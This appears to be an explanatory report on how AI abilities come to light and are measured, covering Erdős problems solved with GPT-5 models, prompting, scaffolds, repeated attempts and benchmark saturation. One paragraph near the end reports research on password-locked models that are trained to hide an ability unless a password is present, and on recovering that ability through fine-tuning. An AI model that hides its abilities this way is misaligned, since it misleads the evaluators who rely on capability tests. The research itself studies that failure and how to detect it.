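In 2024, users began asking chatbots how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The answer is three, but GPT-4o and other leading models often replied two. Around the same time, users found that several of these models said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. GPT-4 had scored 92% on a benchmark of school maths problems in 2023.

Tokens help explain the strawberry mistake. A tokenizer may cut the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives a number for each piece. The number for "berry" doesn't show that it contains two r's, so the model has to learn that separately. If the user puts spaces between the letters, each one usually gets its own token, which makes counting easier. None of the exams or benchmarks in GPT-4's release report asked a model to count letters, perhaps because any person who can pass the bar exam can do it, but the same can't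 be assumed of a system that reads tokens.

Current frontier models rarely miscount the r's in "strawberry". They can spell the word out while reasoning, or count its letters with a line of code. But a correct answer is now weak evidence that a model can count letters, because many web pages give the answer. Better checks are to use less familiar words or to have the model answer without reasoning first. In August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, users found that it counted three b's in "blueberry" when it answered without reasoning.

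The table compares the five cases. None of these abilities or failures had a score in the release results described above.

| Case | Strongest check | Who was surprised? | Main open question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing and stacking, early GPT-4 | The Microsoft team's own follow-up tasks | The public | Did the training data contain similar tasks? |
| Chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 180 automated games, plus Carlini's altered game records | The public; OpenAI probably knew about GPT-4 | How much did assistant training matter? |
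| Naming authors, GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 15,136 unpublished reviews, by Desai and colleagues | The public; unclear for the developers | How much comes from style and how much from content? |
| Locating photographs, o3 | 500 new photographs, by Luo and colleagues | The public; probably not OpenAI | Why did newer OpenAI models do worse? |
| Miscounting letters, GPT-4o and others | Anyone can count the letters | The public; unclear for the developers | How often does it still happen when models answer at once? |

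## How did ChatGPT users come to solve open mathematics problems, and what had the tests said?

In early 2026, two ChatGPT users without mathematics degrees began solving problems that professional mathematicians had left open. The problems were among the thousands that Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed in papers and letters. He often offered cash prizes for answers.

### A list that became a test

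In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom put a couple of hundred of these questions on a website, erdosproblems.com, to track which had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of questions that Erdős had stated vaguely, and he added a comment section to the site in August 2025. The list has since grown to 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

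Bloom's list works quite well as a test of AI, though he didn't design it as one. An open problem has no answer key that could leak into training data. The problems vary widely in difficulty, so a weak model may solve one and a strong model won't quickly solve them all. Anyone can try them, and specialists read the comments. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who works on some of the problems, told Quanta that AI companies realised the list "could effectively be a benchmark".

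But it has no fixed scoring rule. Someone has to read each proof, or translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and then judge whether the result matters. And "open" only means that Bloom knows of no solution. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the status of 111 problems changed from open to solved, and some of the solutions were years old.

### A false success and a real one

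Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They thought the model made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were. If they were right, a tester who described the problems honestly would have underestimated the model (an elicitation gap). But they did not test this in a controlled comparison, and users had been wrong about Piper's photo-location prompt.

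On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now made it twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

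By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. This time nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto checked the logic with Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, and another forum member had ChatGPT write up the result.

Price also developed a routine for such problems. He asks the chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeats this until a solution looks workable. AI companies build scaffolds that automate this kind of loop.

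### Problem 1196

In April 2026 Price gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro. He entered only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he said he didn't know what the problem was and was just trying Erdős problems, as he sometimes did. The model took about 80 minutes to find a solution and another 30 to write it up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

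The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {6, 10, 15}. Each primitive set $A$ has a score,

$$f(A) = \sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a}$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The set {6, 10, 15} scores about 0.16. The set of all primes scores about 1.64, and Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers in the set are large, the highest possible score falls towards 1. Lichtman had managed to bring the limit down to about 1.399.

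Price, Barreto, Lichtman, the mathematician Terence Tao and four others published a tidied version of the proof (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*). The main idea has four steps:

1. Start from a large number and keep dividing by one of its factors, for example 12 → 4 → 2 → 1. Each number in this chain divides all the earlier ones.
2. A primitive set can therefore contain at most one number from any chain.
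3. If we choose the factors at random, the probabilities that the chain passes through each member of the set add up to at most 1.
4. So if the chain passes through every large number $a$ with a probability of about $1/(a \log a)$, the score of the set can't be much more than 1.

The difficulty is to find a way of choosing the factors that gives these probabilities. Earlier researchers had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. The simplest argument of that kind only limits the score to about 1.78. The new proof instead divides $n$ by $q$ with probability

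$$\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log n}$$

where $\Lambda(q)$ is $\log p$ if $q$ is a power of a prime $p$, and 0 otherwise. From 12, the chain divides by 2 with probability 28%, by 3 with probability 44% and by 4 with probability 28%. This rule still favours large primes but doesn't insist on them, and that is enough to bring the limit down to 1.

Price says he can't verify such proofs himself. He sent this one to Barreto, who alerted specialists. Lichtman described the raw output as "actually quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what the model was trying to say. Lichtman and Tao then shortened the proof. The company Math Inc. translated a version into Lean, so a computer has checked the logic. The computer check matters because some of the people involved had ties to OpenAI. Boris Alexeev, the paper's first author, gives an OpenAI address, and Barreto had said he would soon join the company.

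The formula behind the new rule was already well known in related parts of mathematics, but nobody had applied it to this kind of question. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Alexeev and colleagues also use the method to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem and to prove another conjecture from 1966, problem 1217, which GPT-5.4 Pro also solved in an autonomous run. People contributed more to some of the other results, such as the shorter proof, for which they came up with the random chain and suggested two of the key lemmas.

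Tao said it was too early to judge the long-term significance. In a post about the paper on his blog What's new (2026), he distinguished between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Digesting a proof means explaining how it relates to earlier work and where it might lead. In this case, AI tools made the first two steps extremely fast, but the third still took slow work by experts.

### What the maths tests had measured

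A high score on a competition test such as AIME 2025 shows that a model can solve problems people have already solved. The score gives some reason to try the model on harder problems, but it can't show how many open problems the model would solve or whether it would find an approach that specialists had missed.

A challenge called First Proof came closer to testing research mathematics in February 2026. Leading mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts these with short-answer and competition maths, because each one needs a complete argument in a specialised field and an expert to check it. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and said the model might have solved five, according to The Stack. The rules did not allow human help, but OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model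 along the way and had not kept clear records.

So two months before Price's result, there was public evidence that an OpenAI model could do some research mathematics, but it was weak evidence about Erdős problems. Even if all five proofs were correct and the model had no help, five successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%. Price may also have used a different model.

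OpenAI may have been less surprised than the public. It says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) that it tests its models on open research problems during development. In May, it found a counterexample to another of Erdős's conjectures this way, using an unreleased model. This doesn't show that it had tried problem 1196 before releasing GPT-5.4 Pro. Bloom was surprised that, until May, most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though several companies were working on the list with stronger internal models.

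### Failures that nobody announces

People announce the problems a model solves and rarely mention the ones it fails, so a reader who hears of one success can't tell whether the model solves one problem in ten or one in a thousand. Reports of a quick success can also mislead readers about the effort involved. Price wrote on the forum that problem 1196 took a single attempt, while problem 851 took more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's reasoning time.

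The reports also cover a skewed selection of problems. The easiest tend to be solved first, so a model's early successes overstate how well it will do on the rest. Tao thought even problem 1196 was probably easier than people had expected, and that some kind of mental block had kept them from solving it. Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in other areas of mathematics.

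To estimate how often a model would solve an open problem, we need to know how many attempts were made, though whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on that number.

Quanta Magazine reports two such counts from Google DeepMind. In January 2026 a team led by the company described using its Gemini model to go through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Of the 13 answers they reported, four were new and nine were forgotten solutions already in the literature, so Barreto's mistake with problem 333 was an easy one to make.

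In May a second DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means about $300 for every problem attempted, the total was around $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution, compared with $300 if you count only the nine successful attempts.

OpenAI called the ten results it announced in August a selection, and there is only a rumour about how many problems the team tried. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a claim that it was something like 500, which would make the success rate 2%.

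### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. This time OpenAI also said how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

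Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). They took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If the failed attempts took as much computing on average, OpenAI used about 32 hours for each problem on which the model made progress.

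"Progress" covers more than full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the 372.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. These corrections barely change the success rate.

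| Search | Problems tried | Result | Share of those tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 solutions | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 with progress, about 234 fully solved | 9.3% and 5.9% |
| Barreto and Price, December 2025 to April 2026 | Unknown | Several solutions, including 728 and 1196 | Unknown |

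The three searches used different problems as well as different models, so the rising percentages don't measure how fast models improved. A company can raise its success rate by choosing easier problems. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% rate from an earlier announcement, which shows how widely such figures can vary.

Still, because the number of attempts is known, we can make a prediction that we couldn't make from user reports. If OpenAI gave the same model another 1,000 problems, chosen in the same way, we would expect progress on roughly 90 of them. With 4,000 attempts, the margin of error on the 9.3% is only about 0.9 percentage points. We can also tell that the model made no reported progress on more than 3,600 problems, which a reader couldn't have learned from the 722 manuscripts alone.

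The day after the release, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate (Marcus, 2026, *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*). The figure of 4,000 answers much of the complaint about the failure rate. The complaint about the procedure is stronger, because OpenAI released the prompts it used for only ten of the proofs. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the primes are spaced. That result did not come from the standard procedure, so the average of three hours does not indicate how long it took.

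Outsiders can't repeat the October search either, because OpenAI has not released the model. Unlike the October search, Price's experiment has no public count of failures, but anyone with the right ChatGPT subscription could give problem 1196 to the same model and see what it did.

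## How much does measured ability depend on how a model is asked and equipped?

When Liam Price works on Erdős problems, he has a fresh copy of the chatbot check each solution, then repeats the loop. This changes nothing inside the model. Researchers have found that some such methods improve performance as much as switching to a model many times larger, while some well-known prompting tricks no longer help.

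### Measuring a gain in training computing

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computing to get the same improvement without the method. They calculate it in four steps:

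1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing $C$.
2. Measure its score again with the new method.
3. On a curve of scores for models without the method, find the computing $C'$ that would give the second score.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

In one of their cases, a model writes many solutions to a maths problem and a second model, called a verifier, picks one. Using about 200 times more training computing raised accuracy from 52% to 72%. Training the verifier on people's judgements of every step, instead of only on final answers, raised accuracy by 8 points with no larger model. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing, 8 of those 20 points correspond to

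$$\frac{C'}{C} = 200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments, and often had too few results to draw a curve. In those cases they gave a lower bound. If a small model with the method beats a large one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's. The table gives one estimate for each of the main methods.

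| Method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computing | Running cost, as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | Over 26 | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | PaLM on school maths | About 9 | None | 10 |
| Tools | Toolformer on facts, maths and dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
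| Scaffold | GPT-3.5 on short Python programs | Over 10 | None | 80 |
| Many attempts with selection | GPT-3 on school maths, best of 100 | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | PaLM on competition maths | Over 67 | 10% | 1 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the same study, reports that some methods improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. The cost excludes the labor of developing the methods.

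These figures are rough, and several are probably too high. Inventors of a method tend to publish the benchmarks on which it does well. The largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, which makes gains measured against it look larger, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in more recent models. A large gain can also mean that more computing power in training hardly improves scores on that test. For a task that no model can do unaided, such as running chemistry experiments with robotic equipment, the measure is meaningless because there is no trend in unaided performance to compare against.

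We also can't multiply the gains together, which for the six in the table would give a factor of about 80 million. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as more methods are applied to the same task, though they had too little data to check. This seems likely because different methods often correct the same mistakes. If a model avoids an arithmetic slip by writing out its steps, adding a verifier to catch such slips helps less.

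### Prompts that stopped helping

In 2020, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored higher on SuperGLUE with a few solved examples in its prompt than the 175-billion-parameter version did without any. For several years, testers routinely included such examples.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought examples on newer open models, using the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, the examples raised scores mainly by getting models to write answers in a form the standard scoring script could read. The script took the last number in a reply as the answer, and models without examples often put their answer inside a formatting command that the script misread. After the researchers corrected the script, recent models usually did as well or better without examples. With the strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, replacing half the text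 of the examples with "XXX" made little difference. Older and weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B did reason better with examples, which is consistent with the earlier findings.

In 2020, AI Dungeon players discovered by chance that they could prompt a model to reason step by step. Google researchers made this a standard technique in 2022 under the name chain-of-thought prompting. It improved a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model's performance on school maths more than making the model nine times as large did. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) pooled results from over 100 papers, ran their own tests on 14 models, and found large benefits mainly in maths and logic.

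Working in steps still matters, but developers now train reasoning models to do it without being told. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking these models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and made answers take 20–80% longer.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more training computing an older model would have needed to match a reasoning model's scores. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and finds that GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times its training computing to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across three maths and science benchmarks and two companies' models, the central estimate is about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100 times. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning training and the longer answers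 contributed about equally to the improvement. The estimates assume that Epoch AI has correctly guessed which older model each reasoning model came from.

Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it looked at. Reasoning models were also barely ahead of other models on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can tell where a photograph was taken. So o3's skill at that task, which surprised many users, may have come mostly from something other than its reasoning.

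A prompt that suits one model can also lower its successor's score. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares a plain step-by-step instruction with a more elaborate prompt that adds constraints on how to reason. On 100 problems, the elaborate prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97% but lowered GPT-5's from 99% to 97%. Differences this small on 100 problems could easily be chance, but on the full set of 1,317 problems GPT-5 made 48 errors with the plain instruction and 31 more with the elaborate one. A tester who reused GPT-4o's best prompt would have slightly underestimated GPT-5.

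### Tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts

Tools tend to help with particular tasks. Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat the far larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates, but did not get significantly better at translation, despite having a translator.

Scaffolds matter more for long tasks, in which a model has to look things up, open files and recover from its own mistakes. In the table's example, GPT-3.5 used a scaffold called LATS to write code, test it and try again along several branches. With this scaffold, it beat GPT-4, which had only a few worked examples.

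The best recent comparison is by Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions:

- a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting
- a team of three roles, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor does the work and a rater reviews it
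- a two-stage design in which the model writes a plan and then starts afresh with that plan in its prompt

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. That figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault that mostly hit the two more elaborate scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong, the gap is 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The three-role team beat the simple loop for Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that tested all five models in one scaffold could therefore rank them incorrectly.

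Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the gaps. The simple loop had a web browser and the other two scaffolds had a search tool, so the tools may account for part of the difference. The difference between the best and worst of three also can't be negative, so even three equally good scaffolds would show a small gap by chance. Neither problem is likely to explain a 28-point gap. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes to save money, so the results may not apply to the way people normally use these models.

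Starace cites a finding by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. But in a study of six frontier models on safety benchmarks, also cited by Starace, scaffolds made little difference when the question format stayed the same.

Repeated attempts are the simplest method of all. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

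$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model may make the same mistake every time. A person or program also has to recognise the right answer among the 100. In the GPT-3 example, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a verifier chose one. Together they beat the 175-billion-parameter version, which answered once.

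Repeated attempts are most useful where answers are easy to check. A computer can run a program or check a Lean proof, so a developer can test thousands of attempts. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, is an extreme case. A small version that generated a million candidate programs for each problem outperformed a version that was trained with about 100 times as much computing but generated only a thousand.

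### Fine-tuning, and a skill that prompts did not bring out

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a better score may reflect new knowledge as well as an ability that was already there. The PaLM example in the table reflects both. Google trained the model further on 118 gigabytes of scientific text with the formulas intact. A version with 8 billion parameters then beat the ordinary 540-billion-parameter one on competition maths. The extra training used a tenth as much computing as the original training, and the model surely learned some mathematics from it.

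A method that gives the model no correct answers is better evidence of an ability it already had. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models write their own training labels. One task used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the model had to say which was by the man. The procedure works like this:

1. Give a few pairs random labels. Eight was often a good number.
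2. Pick another pair and find the label that the model considers most probable, given all the pairs labelled so far.
3. Correct any contradictions, such as labels that attribute both posts in a pair to the man.
4. Keep the new label if it improves the score of the whole set. Occasionally keep a worse one, especially early on, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

The score is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I$$

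where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label, $I$ the number of contradictions and $\alpha$ a weight. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each one from the rest, which usually happens when they all follow a single idea that the model has already learned. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

This method reached about 80% accuracy on the blog posts, where guessing would give 50%, and did as well as training on the true answers. Ordinary prompts to commercial chat models and prompts with human-labelled examples both did worse. The five people in the study were right only about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, so their labels were a poor guide for the model. A tester who relied on either kind of prompt would have underestimated what the model could infer about a writer.

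The method can only bring out what the model has already learned. To show this, Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun.

### The programming interface and the chat product

Most benchmark scores come from testing a model through its developer's programming interface, while most people use a chat product. The product can add hidden instructions, moderation and web search to the same model.

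In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), researchers put 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant in both ways, each with and without web search. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of knowledge about safety. The researchers asked each question three times in each setup, which produced 4,812 answers.

| Benchmark and setting | Programming interface | ChatGPT |
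| --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, with search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without search, ChatGPT scored 2.6 to 2.8 points lower. Search lowered every score, by as much as 8 points, so giving a model another tool does not always help. With search, ChatGPT moved ahead on SafetyBench. The study treats each product as a whole, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT's hidden instructions or something else caused the differences.

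Chance accounted for much of the variation. In the worst case, ChatGPT with search on BBQ, the model's three answers were not all the same on 21% of the questions. Answers from the two interfaces disagreed only 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as repeated answers from one interface. Refusals were even less stable. The model refused six times across four questions, and never refused the same question on all three tries.

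These differences in accuracy are much smaller than those between scaffolds, but multiple-choice questions leave little room for a product to affect the answer. The product mattered much more when Claude Fable 5.2 was asked to identify who wrote Reddit comments, because it declined to answer far more often in Claude Code.

### What published tests leave out

Readers need to know a test's setup if it can change the score this much. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor examined how often academic papers report the setup. They collected 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026, and used a language model to select the 18,574 papers that tested a named model in a field such as medicine, law or programming.

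The best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of the test. These points are on an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

Every version of the calculation shows this lag, but its size is uncertain because most papers don't include the date of testing. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that did give a usable date, the median was 3.52. Those papers may be unusual in other ways, but "a few points" is as defensible a summary as "ten".

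Papers rarely give enough detail to rule out that a good model was tested badly, which is a separate mistake from testing an old model. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% said in the abstract whether the mode was on, and 21.2% did so in the full texts that the researchers could obtain. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported all the settings that applied to their model. Yet about half of all abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" in general.

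*Frontier Lag* uses a simple calculation to show why small omissions could matter. Suppose that nine features of a test, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode, are each slightly worse than they could be, and that each one preserves 95% of what the model would otherwise achieve. Together they preserve

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63$$

A model that could solve 80% of the tasks would then solve about 50%, although no single feature looks bad. If each feature were at 90%, only 39% would remain.

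Gringras and Salahshoor warn that the calculation treats the nine factors as independent, which they aren't. Its predictions can therefore be too high or too low, as an invented example shows. A model scores 90% on some sums when it has both a calculator and room to reason, 88% with either one, and 60% with neither. Removing either one lowers the score by only 2 points, so multiplying the two effects predicts a score of 86% with neither. The real score is 60% because either one could largely make up for the absence of the other. If a second model also scores 90% with both, but 60% with only one or neither, multiplying predicts 40% with neither. That is far too low, because removing the second does no further harm.

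The audit's worked example from a real benchmark has the same weakness and some others. It lowers a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified to 9.9% in nine steps. Six of the steps are estimates based on other comparisons, and four also switch to a different model. The example illustrates how losses might add up, but it is not a measurement. The audit also didn't rerun any of the papers' tests, so we don't know how many of their conclusions would change with a newer model or a better setup.

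### Telling inability from poor elicitation

When a model fails a test, the easiest check is to read what it wrote. Cheng and colleagues found correct answers that a script had parsed incorrectly, and some runs in Starace's experiment failed because of a fault in the software that connected the scaffold to the model. A refusal isn't evidence of inability either, particularly if the model answers the same question on the next try.

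If the answers really are wrong, a tester can supply part of the solution and see what changes. *STaD* (2026) describes a method that breaks a problem into steps and gives the model the results of some of them. If the model then succeeds, it probably went wrong on the steps it was given. On a set of problems about time, for example, models handled only 23–35% of the steps that required understanding dates and times written in ordinary language. Success with this help shows which part to work on and may suggest a fix, such as a calendar tool, but it doesn't show that the model can do the whole task.

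A stronger test is to fine-tune the model on a few good demonstrations. So few examples can't teach much, so a large improvement suggests that most of the skill was already there. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this method on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers knew the ability was present, so they could check whether fine-tuning recovered it without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, even when they covered only a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the model's answers, often worked too but was less reliable. Abilities hidden for ordinary reasons may be harder or easier to recover than ones locked on purpose.

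However much work testers put into the setup, a failure is usually weaker evidence about a model's ability than a success. A single genuine success in any setup shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that the setup the tester tried didn't work.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Before a test, we think it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. If it has the ability, the tester's setup brings it out 60% of the time. If it lacks it, there is still a 2% chance of a pass through luck or a leaked answer. After a pass, the probability that the model has the ability is

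$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.02} \approx 97\%$$

After a failure, it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 29\%$$

So a model that fails the test still has nearly a one-in-three chance of having the ability. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want developers to treat a measured dangerous capability as a lower bound and leave a safety margin above it. If the setup brought out the ability 95% of the time, the chance after a failure would be about 5%. Testers can use password-locked models to estimate how often their own methods bring out an ability, at least for locked abilities.

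The asymmetry also depends on the 2%. Contamination raises that figure and makes a pass much weaker evidence.

When a model fails a test, trying a different kind of method helps more than slightly changing the prompt, because similar prompts tend to fail for the same reason. For example, rewording an ordinary chat message would probably not have revealed GPT-4o's chess ability.

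## Does the gap grow after release, or do new tests close it?

When Kelsey Piper reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 could name the writer of a 125-word passage, the model hadn't changed. People had learned of an ability it already had. A run of such discoveries can give the impression that benchmarks are falling further behind, but three separate things happen after a release:

- People discover abilities that the model has had from the start.
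- Developers and users add tools and scaffolds, which can give it new abilities.
- Researchers write benchmarks for abilities that had none.

Here is an invented example of how these changes combine. A model has 500 abilities at release. People know of 100, and benchmarks test 60. A year later, people know of 160 and benchmarks test 80. The last column shows the same year if the developer also adds a tool that gives the model 40 new abilities, of which people notice 10.

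| | At release | A year later | A year later, with the new tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilities the model has | 500 | 500 | 540 |
| Abilities people know about | 100 | 160 | 170 |
| Abilities that benchmarks test | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Known but untested | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| All untested | 440 | 420 | 460 |

Without the tool, the number of known but untested abilities doubles from 40 to 80, although the model is the same. The coverage gap, which also includes abilities nobody has found yet, shrinks from 440 to 420. This gap grows only when the tool adds abilities faster than researchers write benchmarks.

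Nobody knows how many abilities a model has, and the count depends on whether translation, say, is one ability or one for every pair of languages. A growing list of discoveries therefore can't show that the gap between what models can do and what benchmarks test is growing. Discoveries help to close that gap, because they give researchers something new to test.

### From discovery to saturated test

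A benchmark that closes part of the gap may not stay useful for long. It can go through a cycle:

1. Someone finds an ability, and other people confirm it.
2. Researchers build a set of tasks and a scoring rule to measure it.
3. Developers publish their scores and work to raise them.
4. The best models all score near the top (saturation), and researchers build a harder benchmark.

A test can follow a discovery within months. Users noticed in April 2025 that o3 was good at working out where photographs were taken, and Luo and colleagues published a test of this skill with 500 new photographs the same year.

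Once developers compete on a benchmark, a higher score may come from contamination or from training for the test rather than from greater skill, as Fodor argued.

Models that look equally good on a saturated benchmark can score very differently on a newer version of it. This happened with Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published scores for seven models on an older and a newer version in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). On the older version, Cognition's own model, SWE-2, scored 92.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%. On the newer one, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

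### The life of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a benchmark for repairing software. It was based on a job programmers already do, not on a surprising discovery. The original version, from 2023, has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. More than half come from Django and SymPy, according to the breakdown in Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026).

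Each problem starts from a bug report that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Software then runs tests that the model can't see. Some failed on the old code and should now pass, and the others passed before and should still pass. The model solves the problem only if its change passes every test.

Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems. In August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, the 500 problems they approved. In early 2025 the best models solved 40–52% of them, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

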